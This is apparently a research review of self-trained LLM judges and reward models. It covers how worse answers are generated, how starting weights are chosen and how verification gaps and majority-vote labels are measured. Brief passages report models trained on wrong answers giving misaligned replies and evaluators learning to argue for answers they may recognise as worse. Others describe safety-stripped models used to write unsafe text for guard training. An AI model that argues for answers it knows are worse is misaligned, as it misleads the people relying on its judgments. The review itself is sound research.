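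Having the right type of error in the data isn't always enough. Lin and colleagues trained on many image captions, yet accuracy on one captioning test, NoCaps, fell from 58% to 52%. They suspect this is because NoCaps images are more varied than the ones in their training set.

In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) tested how well models can reproduce students' errors. They used school math questions whose wrong options teachers had written to match common misconceptions. They described a misconception to a model and asked which option a student who held it would choose. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions itself but picked the option matching the misconception only 66.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.4% and 40.8% on the same two tasks.

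The models also invented wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, 44.7% of these matched one that the teachers had written, compared with 22.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A consistency check helped the weaker model most, raising Llama's match rate to 37.1% and GPT-4.1's to 49.0%. In this check, a model guesses which misconception would lead to the wrong answer, then works through the problem with that misconception. The answer passes if this produces the same mistake.

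The language model mistakes that an evaluator has to catch may not resemble children's mistakes in arithmetic. But the study shows that solving a problem and writing a believable wrong solution are separate skills, and that models are much worse at the second. A benchmark of correct answers could therefore easily overstate how well a model writes training pairs.

### Writers that refuse

A model may also refuse to write a bad answer, or respond with something unusable. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) needed confident wrong answers to harmless questions about trivia, cooking and sports. For trivia, they had a second model sort the results into four groups: refusals, correct answers, wrong answers with a hint that they were wrong, and wrong answers with no hint. They kept only the last group. They give no refusal rates, so it is unclear how much of the output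 a builder should expect to lose.

A hint in a training pair is more damaging than a refusal because it makes the worse answer easy for the judge to find. Absurd answers are also easy to identify as worse. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to make its answers more wrong, it went from placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid to placing it in the Gulf of Mexico.

Their main finding is that a model trained directly on such answers gives more misaligned replies to unrelated questions. With math problems, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. A self-trained evaluator avoids the most direct form of this because it learns to write only the judgments. But when a label is wrong, the evaluator learns to argue for an answer it may recognize as worse. It is an open question whether a small share of these judgments does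 comparable harm.

The modified instructions that Wang and colleagues used largely avoid refusals on ordinary topics, because the model only has to write a good answer to a related question. This may be one reason the modified instructions produced a better evaluator than bad answers written on request, although the three-point difference again comes from a single run of each method. The method doesn't carry over to safety, because a safety-trained model may refuse both a dangerous request and its modified version, in which case the pair contains two refusals.

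The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of guard models, which classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The Qwen team's safety-aligned models rarely produced unsafe answers, so the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, to write them. Several instruction-tuned Qwen models then voted on the labels. Compared with human labels, the voted labels had an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

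*X-Guard* (2025) similarly uses a Llama model stripped of its safety training to write and a panel of other models to judge. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) also found that ordinary prompting seldom produced harmful answers. They wanted examples at four levels of severity, so they trained separate writer models for each level on answers that people had checked.

Wang and colleagues set the condition that the starting model should already be fairly well aligned. Guard models don't compare pairs of answers, but their developers' experience is relevant to this condition. It makes sense for the first judge, which has to recognize the better answer, but alignment can make it harder for a model to write the worse answers. A builder who needs safety examples may therefore want separate models, an aligned one to judge and a less aligned one to write. The less aligned model needs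 careful handling because it will also produce harmful text for other purposes.

### Mistakes that nobody has to invent

When answers can be checked, a builder can collect a model's real mistakes instead of having it invent them. Wang and colleagues had a model solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, several times, then paired a solution that reached the known answer with one that didn't. The label comes from the answer key, so it doesn't depend on the model's opinion or its skill at imitating errors. Saha and colleagues added 4,141 pairs of this kind to their 17,588 WildChat pairs, again using Mixtral to write the solutions for a Llama judge.

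Training pairs mostly improve the evaluator on the subject they cover. When Wang and colleagues trained for one round on the GSM8K pairs, the Reasoning score reached 83.0, the highest of the four sources they compared. The Chat Hard score hardly changed, whereas the reasoning questions from WildChat had raised it by almost 12 points. The mixture used by Saha and colleagues is therefore sensible, since each kind of pair covers something the other misses.

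This method also changes which model is suited to writing the data. It needs both right and wrong answers, so a model that solves every problem or none of them can't supply the data alone. The two answers can come from different models, though. *No Need for Explanations* (2025), a study of whether models learn from mistakes shown in a prompt, took wrong answers from older Llama models, identified by an automatic check of the final number, and used GPT-4 to write correct answers where the dataset had none. A weak model is useful here because its errors come from real attempts at the problem, but they may be cruder than those of the newer models that the evaluator will have to judge.

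Open-ended questions have no answer key, but a builder can still get a worse answer without asking for one, by having a model's first response refined and treating the original as the worse of the two. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, though they were training chatbots rather than judges. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against GPT-4 rose from 6.6% to 34.0%. When they instead drew five ordinary responses and had a small scoring model pick the best and worst, the win rate reached only 11.6%.

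The model that refined the answers had been trained on 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Dong and colleagues therefore avoided needing a model to write bad answers by relying on a stronger outside model for examples of good ones.

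## Choosing the weights to train

Training on about twenty thousand judgments can teach a model to compare answers but probably not much new mathematics or law, so the evaluator has to get most of that knowledge from its starting weights. Two groups have tested how much the starting weights matter by training many models on the same data and comparing the results. Both trained reward models that output a score. The labels came from people or from a stronger model, so neither experiment is a self-training loop, but both isolate the effect of the starting weights.

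### Forty models on the same human labels

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, the human annotations that Wang and colleagues also used for comparison. Ahrabian's team tuned the learning rate separately for each model so that an unsuitable setting wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. They then scored every reward model on RewardBench.

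In December 2024, many builders chose Llama out of habit, and about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard had started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues divided their models into three size groups and compared each one with the Llama in its group. Replacing the Llama with the best model in the group raised the score by 3% to 14% in relative terms, so a 14% gain on a score of 70 would be about ten points. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts, both when trained on preference pairs and when trained on separate ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

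These models are now old, so the ranking is of little use today. But the size of the differences suggests that a builder who takes the usual model without trying others could lose several points.

### Pretrained-only against instruction-tuned weights

Ahrabian and colleagues also trained reward models from five versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained-only version, Meta's Instruct version, and the three versions of Tulu 3 that Ai2 built from the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison in a larger project, in which they trained 120 reward models. They trained on 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets, or both. The table gives their best result for each starting model from training on both sets.

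| Starting weights | RewardBench, after training on HelpSteer2 | RewardBench 2, after training on both larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after instruction tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained-only | not in this comparison | 68.2 |
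| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | not in this comparison | 73.3 |

In both studies, the pretrained-only Llama was the worst starting model. On RewardBench, it nearly matched the others in the Chat category, scoring 93.9 against 95.3 for the instruction-tuned Tulu. It was far behind on Chat Hard (53.7 against 70.8) and Safety (64.7 against 84.9). So given some human examples, a pretrained-only model can recognize an obviously better chat answer, but it does much worse when an answer subtly misses the instruction or when the right response may be a refusal.

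The instruction-tuned Tulu outscores the pretrained-only Llama by 11.3 points in one study and 3.3 in the other. The gap may be smaller in the second study because its larger preference sets taught the pretrained-only model some of what it lacked, but the studies also used different benchmarks.

About half of the Instruct models' lead on RewardBench 2 comes from one domain, the questions with several right answers. To do well there, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. A judge that only picks the better of two answers doesn't need to space its scores this way. Without that domain, the lead shrinks from 7.9 to 5.1 points for Llama and from 5.1 to 2.7 for Qwen. The gain in checking whether an answer obeys a precise instruction is more relevant to a judge. The score for that rose from 36.2 to 44.4 in both families.

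Some strengths come from the model family. The reward model trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in mathematics, while one trained from a Llama model ten times as large scored 69.9. The reward model trained from the pretrained-only Qwen scored 68.3, still above the 61.7 of the one trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Malik and colleagues found that the preference data had no clear effect on mathematics scores, so anyone building a mathematics judge should probably start with a model that is already good at mathematics.

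A model's family and version can matter as much as its size. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for the instruction-tuned Tulu. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu scored 72.2, slightly below the small Llama and Qwen Instruct models. The researchers tried fewer settings on the large models, so these results may understate the benefit of size.

### The disagreement over preference training

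The two studies disagree about preference training after instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Tulu 3 became a worse starting model with each later stage, with scores falling from 84.2 to 81.6 and then 80.2, even though these stages had made it better at following instructions. Nearly half of the loss was in the Reasoning category, which is surprising because the final stage included training on mathematics. They suggest that aligning a model with human preferences slightly weakens its other abilities, but acknowledge that they had too few models to establish the reason. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found the later versions half a point better.

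Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also tested some of their reward models on the original RewardBench. One that started from the instruction-tuned Tulu scored 85.9, while two that started from the final version scored 83.7 and 81.6. The better of those two scored slightly higher than the instruction-tuned one on RewardBench 2. On the older test, their results agree with the finding that later training hurts. But the two reward models from the final version differed only in whether they had trained for two passes through the data or one, and that alone changed the score by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the 2.2-point gap between the better of them and the one that started from the instruction-tuned Tulu.

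The amount of data may matter too. When Malik and colleagues used only one of their two preference sets, the instruction-tuned Tulu was the best of the three versions, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. It fell behind only when they combined the sets. HelpSteer2 is much smaller than either set, so training on it would have been less likely to erase a small disadvantage in the starting weights.

Malik and colleagues did most of their tuning on the instruction-tuned Tulu and report the best run for each starting model, which favors the model with the most attempts. Pairs of runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point on RewardBench 2, so a half-point lead for the later versions is weak evidence that they are better starting points. The four-point fall on the original RewardBench is harder to attribute to tuning or chance, but it comes from one family of models.

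Meta's Instruct model is evidence that preference training does not always make a model a worse starting point. Meta also trained it on preferences, yet it was the best of the small Llama-based starting models on RewardBench 2. With the same data and settings, it also beat the instruction-tuned Tulu on the original RewardBench, by 88.9 to 85.9. How well a developer carries out the later training may matter more than whether it includes preferences.

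These experiments give much stronger support to Wang and colleagues' condition that the starting model be instruction-tuned than to their condition that it be aligned. But both experiments took their preferences from an outside source. In a self-trained pipeline, a model has to supply the preferences itself, so alignment could matter more there.

### Judges trained on generated pairs

Saha et al. and Whitehouse et al. both trained judges on generated pairs of answers, starting from more than one set of weights. In EvalPlanner, Saha et al.'s method, the starting model writes five evaluation plans for each instruction without seeing the answers. It carries out each plan eight times, four with each order of the answers, which gives 40 judgments per pair. The first round of training, fine-tuning followed by DPO, uses 5,000 pairs. The updated model then judges the remaining 17,000 or so pairs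 for a second round of DPO.

The researchers ran this procedure on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both models used the same pairs of answers, but each wrote its own plans and judgments, so the better starting model may also have produced better training data. The comparison can't separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data, but a builder running a self-training loop would get both.

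Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs for J1, their reinforcement learning method, and applied it to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. During training, the model writes five judgments for each prompt and receives a reward for each correct verdict. They also report results for an 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner judge.

| Starting weights | Judge training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
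|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | EvalPlanner | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | J1 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | None | 84.0 | 64.9 | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | EvalPlanner | 93.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
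| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | EvalPlanner | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | J1 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |

FollowBenchEval contains 205 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer meets every constraint in the instruction and the other breaks at least one. On this test and JudgeBench, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score about 25%.

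After EvalPlanner training, the judges built from the two 70-billion-parameter starting models scored within 0.1 points of each other on RewardBench. On the other three benchmarks, the judge that started from Llama 3.3 led by 2.1 to 8.8 points. Its leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval each come to about 20 pairs, so chance could explain part of them, though it was ahead on all three. A builder who looked only at RewardBench would have seen almost no difference. Scores before training predicted these results inconsistently. Llama 3.3 already led by 7.8 points on FollowBenchEval, but on JudgeBench it started slightly behind and finished well ahead.

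The difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters is much larger. After J1 training, the small model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 without J1 training on RewardBench and beat it by almost four points on RM-Bench, but still trailed it on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval. The trained judges' RewardBench scores are also somewhat inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used them to choose which saved copy of each model to keep.

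The same limit appears on Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that combines checkable answers with human choices. The small J1 judge scored 59.8 overall, or 61.3 with a majority vote over 32 judgments, while the untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 with a single judgment. On the part with checkable answers, swapping the order of the two answers changed the small judge's verdict on 36.8% of pairs and the large judge's on 21.9%. Adding a reward for consistency reduced the small judge's figure to 28.7%.

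EvalPlanner worked less well on the small model, raising its score by 13.5 points on RewardBench but lowering it slightly on JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations. The large models' scores didn't fall on any of the four benchmarks in the table. A training method that works at 70 billion parameters may teach a small model something much narrower, and a builder who tests on only one benchmark can miss this.

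Model size seems to matter more here than it did for reward models that output a score, possibly because these judges often work out their own answer before comparing the two they are given. Whitehouse and colleagues saw their judges do this, and a small model will get more of those answers wrong. But the two groups used different data and benchmarks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Pretrained-only and reasoning-trained starts for judges

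A judge that writes its reasoning has to follow a prompt and give a verdict in the right form, which should make it harder to start from a pretrained-only model. But a stronger model can teach these skills. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-32B. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses from labeled datasets and kept the judgments that were correct with the two responses in either order. After fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples, including some ordinary chat, the model scored 87.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the Instruct version without judge training.

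They then took pairs that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently, sampled the fine-tuned model's judgments of them, and trained it with DPO on the correct and incorrect judgments. This raised the score to 92.7. The Instruct version reached 91.8 with DPO alone. The result suggests that the starting model matters less when later training supplies the missing skills. It doesn't show that a pretrained-only start is better, because the Instruct version never trained on GPT-4o's judgments. A self-training loop that starts from pretrained-only weights has no GPT-4o judgments from which to learn those skills.

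Work on general models suggests the same. In *Intern-S1* (2025), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory used a small model to compare pretrained-only and instruction-tuned starts before building a large scientific model. After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned start did better only in coding. The team guesses that the earlier instruction tuning had added new coding skill, while in other subjects it had only brought out abilities the pretrained model already had. New training can bring those out again. If this is right, the gap between the starts will be widest for abilities that the evaluator's own training data doesn't cover.

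Reasoning models are another option. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on 800,000 long reasoning examples from its much larger R1 model, and Whitehouse and colleagues tested the results as judges. Without any training in judging, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 80.8 on RM-Bench, against 69.5 for Llama 3.3 Instruct, and almost matched the J1 judge. On RewardBench it was only 1.5 points better than the Instruct model, and on JudgeBench it was 2.6 points worse. Practice at reasoning therefore helps with some kinds of judging. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train these models with J1, so their results don't show whether a reasoning model would also be the better judge after that training.

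### Screening the candidates

A builder can't train every available model as an evaluator. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU hours in their experiments on 40 models, roughly 110 hours per model, and none of the models was large. They therefore examined whether existing benchmark scores could predict which models would make good reward models.

Among 33 common benchmarks, several had correlations of 0.8 or more with the final RewardBench score. The highest was for ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool them. But the candidate models ranged from half a billion to ten billion parameters, and larger models do better at almost everything. That alone can produce a high correlation, even if a benchmark can't predict which of two models of the same size will score higher on RewardBench.

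The researchers also measured how well each benchmark identified the best models. They kept only benchmarks whose top five included at least two of the five best reward models and whose top ten included at least seven of the ten best. Two out of five is better than chance, which would give fewer than one on average, but someone who tried only a benchmark's top five could still miss the three best models. Even the benchmarks that met this standard did poorly near the top of the ranking.

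Combining a few measures worked better. The researchers fitted a regression that ended up using five:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two coding benchmarks
- ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language
- IFEval, the instruction-following test
- the number of parameters

Shortlists of five to ten models chosen this way overlapped with the true best models 18% more on average than shortlists chosen using the single benchmark with the highest correlation. The predicted scores were off by about 3%. But the researchers appear to have measured the overlap on the same 40 models they used to fit the final regression, so it would probably be lower for new models.

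The five measures also reflect what RewardBench contains. Code makes up 69% of its Reasoning category, which helps explain why two of the five are coding benchmarks. For a judge of legal answers or mathematics, it makes more sense to screen candidates on that subject and on instruction following. The candidates should come from several model families. If the evaluator will later be used to train another model, at least one candidate should share that model's lineage, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different lineage did much worse in that role.

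High scores may be a poor guide to how much a model will improve. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on choosing a model for reinforcement learning in general. In one study it cites, models that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning did not reliably score higher after reinforcement learning. Error on held-out examples was a better predictor, as was pass@k with a large k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is right). Another study linked poor results to models that had trained for too long and produced little variety.

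Pass@k can mislead when the model is a judge, because a judge that guesses at random passes it as easily as it passes the 15-attempt filter that Wang and colleagues used. A builder should therefore measure it on problems with many possible answers. Variety in the model's judgments is easier to check directly, by sampling about ten judgments of each pair of responses. EvalPlanner needs both right and wrong judgments of a pair to learn from it, and J1 learns from differences in reward between judgments, so neither can learn from a pair if the model gives the same verdict every time.

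The most reliable test is to train each of the last few candidates briefly and compare the results. A small run can produce most of the improvement: Saha and colleagues reached 92.3 on RewardBench with 5,000 pairs, against 93.9 with the full set. The builder should use their own pipeline, run each candidate more than once, and compare the candidates on at least two benchmarks where strong judges still score differently. They should save a different test for the final evaluator. If the candidates differ by only about a point, the builder may as well choose the one that costs less to run.

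## Measuring whether the starting model is capable enough

*Self-Taught Evaluators* requires a capable starting model but gives no way to measure capability. Scores for answering questions are not enough to measure it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not make it better at checking them, although training it to check did improve its answers. A builder therefore needs to measure checking directly, usually by the generation-verification gap.

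### The gap and how to calculate it

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap for a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them. The checker scores every answer, and a filter keeps only those with high enough scores. If J(f) is the average quality of all the answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

When answers are either right or wrong, J is the share that are right. If the same model both generates and checks the answers, the gap measures how much its checking improves them.

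Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. The checker accepts 80% of the right answers, which is 32, and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 24. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57% are right, compared with 40% before filtering, so the gap is 17 points. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, filtering would lower the share of right answers and the gap would be negative.

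The gap has little room to grow when most answers are already right. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its checker is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question x by the largest gain possible on that question and then averages over all questions:

relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [J(f after filtering by g, on x) − J(f, on x)] / [U − J(f, on x)]

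U is the highest possible score, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers. If all the questions in the example are equally hard, the checker achieves 17 of a possible 60 points, a relative gap of 29%.

Both numbers depend on how often the writer is right, as well as on the checker's skill. The next table keeps the checker's acceptance rates at 80% and 40% and changes only the writer's accuracy.

| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
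|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points | 9% |
| 40% | 57% | 17 points | 29% |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points | 44% |

The relative gap rises from 9% to 44% even though the checker is no better. To compare two candidate judges fairly, a builder should give both the same answers to check and record how often each accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

The gap is simpler to calculate for a judge that compares two answers. If each pair has one right and one wrong answer, a random choice is right half the time. A judge that chooses correctly 70% of the time has a gap of 20 percentage points and a relative gap of 40%.

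### How the gap changes with model size

Song and colleagues tested pretrained-only models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They left out chat models for most of the study because training after pretraining can already include rounds of self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once.

Researchers used three kinds of check to measure whether the starting model is capable enough. In the simplest, the model gives no reasons, and its score for an answer is the probability it assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the second, the model writes a short justification followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the third, the model compares answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. Of the three, the tournament is closest to what an evaluator does.

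These are some results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The tournament had five rounds, enough to reduce 32 answers to one.

| Model | Right before filtering | Gap with written scores | Relative gap with written scores | Gap after tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 3.9 |
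| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% | 5.7 |

With written scores, the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Part of this growth must come from the larger models' better answers, as in the calculation above. But if the largest Qwen-2 model had been no better than the smallest at telling right answers from wrong ones, its relative gap would have been only about 5%, assuming equally hard questions. Most of the rise to 14.3% therefore seems to come from better checking.

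Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves. Their figures show this clearly only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, whose gap ranged from −3.7 to 0.4 points across all the checks. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had small positive gaps with most methods. Their gaps stayed below one point when they had to write a justification, but were between 2 and 5 points when Song and colleagues used only the probability of the word "Correct" and kept the top 20% or 30% of answers. Small models may therefore have some information about which answers are right that they can't yet use in a written judgment. That would be a serious weakness in a judge that has to explain its verdicts, though training might correct it.

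Parameter count is a poor predictor of which models have this weakness. Qwen-2 1.5B had a much larger gap with written scores than Llama-2 7B, which has more than four times as many parameters but answered far fewer questions correctly.

Size predicts the tournament results even less well. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.8 points, while the 70B version lost 0.4. The later rounds are difficult because the remaining wrong answers have already beaten others, so they tend to be the ones the model mistakes for correct.

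The pattern is also less reliable in chat and instruction-tuned models, which builders usually start from. When Song and colleagues repeated some of the tests on these models, the relative gap grew with size in Llama-2-Chat but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. A builder therefore can't use the growth in pretrained-only models to work out how large an instruction-tuned judge needs to be.

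### When one model checks another's answers

Many pipelines use one model to write answers and another to check them. Song and colleagues tested this setup by pairing models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with the checker's size and shrank with the writer's size, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a small model checked a larger one.

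A candidate's gap on its own answers can therefore be misleading. If another model will write the training pairs, the builder should measure the candidate on that model's answers. The finished evaluator may also have to judge newer and stronger models, and a candidate that can barely judge the training pairs is likely to struggle with their answers.

### Tasks where checking adds little

An easy checking procedure is of little use to a model that can't carry it out reliably. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers and confirming that the original ones are still there. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and checking its own solutions raised this by 17 points, almost tripling its accuracy. Checking did not improve the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. The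 researchers suspect that most models had seen examples of checked mathematics in pretraining, but not of checked sudoku.

By contrast, checking improved even the largest models by less than one point on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Song and colleagues explain that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates this explanation. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on rewordings of them. The models learned to recognize a correct fact before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts faster than the ability to recognize them.

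Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. If a judge with these rates checked a correct score and an incorrect one separately and broke ties at random, it would choose the correct one about 84% of the time, assuming the two checks are independent. So a model can judge facts fairly well even when it can't reliably recall them.

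The two studies' results may differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. In the trivia test, each model checked its own mistakes, which must have been plausible enough for it to generate. In the basketball test, the researchers supplied the wrong scores. This calls for caution when one model both writes and judges the training pairs, because that model may recognize other models' factual errors much better than its own.

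Outdated facts are a particular problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A judge that accepts both has little basis for choosing between them. Smaller versions of commercial models also lost more of their ability to reject incorrect statements than to accept correct ones, so a test that contains only correct answers would miss this weakness.

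### When the judge's votes become the labels

The gap describes a model that filters answers, but some pipelines also use the model to determine the right answer, by collecting several verdicts and treating the most common one as true. The starting model's accuracy matters much more in these pipelines. The 11-billion-parameter vision judge learned partly from labels produced this way.

Suppose a judge chooses between two answers 15 times, and each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least eight verdicts are:

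P(majority right) = sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k)

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 15 verdicts are right.

| One verdict is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |

Voting helps a judge that is right more than half the time and harms one that is right less than half the time. More votes make both effects stronger. With 101 votes, the 60% judge's accuracy would rise to about 98% and the 40% judge's would fall to about 2%.

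Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error in majority-vote labels. A small sample of votes can differ from the model's usual verdict, and more votes correct this. But if the usual verdict is wrong, more votes make the wrong label more certain. They also point out that a builder generally can't detect the second problem without outside labels, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

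A judge's average accuracy can hide this problem. A judge that is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half has an average accuracy of 60%. Majority voting gives the right label on nearly all of the first half but only 5% of the second, so about 52% of the labels are right, compared with 60% for single verdicts. The 79% in the table applies only if the judge is 60% accurate on every pair, and real judges' accuracy varies from pair to pair. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

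*Self-Taught Evaluators* avoids this problem because it labels each pair by how the pair was made, and only one of the judge's 15 verdicts has to match that label. With a judge that is right 40% of the time, it would keep more than 99.9% of the correctly labelled pairs, each with a correct verdict. If majority voting by the same judge set the labels, 79% of the labels would be wrong.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes using a majority answer as a label only when the votes are concentrated and that answer is well ahead of the alternatives. This removes many doubtful labels, but not wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

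Votes from different models may help more than repeated votes from one model, since different models are less likely to share the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model on solutions that matched its own majority answer raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder math problems, by 1.5 points. Using solutions that matched the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, and using those that matched the known correct answer raised it by 5.5. The study doesn't report how much these results vary between runs, so the order of the gains is more informative than their exact sizes.

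### What happens when a weak model trains on its own votes

In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Each model wrote several answers to a problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. This trained the models to answer questions, not to evaluate answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly. The table gives the models' scores on MATH-500.

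| Model size | Before training | Majority-vote labels | Correct labels | Majority votes with an easy-to-hard curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 54.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 |

The largest model did almost as well when trained on its own majority votes as on correct labels, but the smallest model's performance collapsed. Early in training, the smallest model's attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the majority label had to be wrong. It could still learn from the problems when given correct labels, which raised its score by ten points, but it couldn't produce usable labels itself.

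The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with the lowest score but improved the most. It already scored 55.3 on GSM8K, so its 3.8 on MATH-500 may be due more to wrongly formatted answers than to an inability to do mathematics. Rejecting the model because of its MATH-500 score alone would have been a mistake.

Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by sorting the problems into five levels of difficulty and starting with the easiest. They also generated extra problems at each level and ignored any problem on which no two answers agreed. Without the easy-to-hard order, the smallest model scored 20.1, which is below its starting score but far from zero. It scored 24.5 without the extra problems and 30.7 when it was rewarded for answers even if none agreed. The order therefore contributed most, but the other changes seem to have helped prevent a complete collapse.

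The paper's reference list gives wrong authors or titles for several well-known works, including the DeepSeek-R1 paper, so its findings need support from other research. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides some. In its experiments on large sets of math problems, majority-vote training usually improved a model at first and then made it worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The starting model strongly affected how soon training failed. The pretrained-only Llama-3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while an instruction-tuned version improved before it collapsed.

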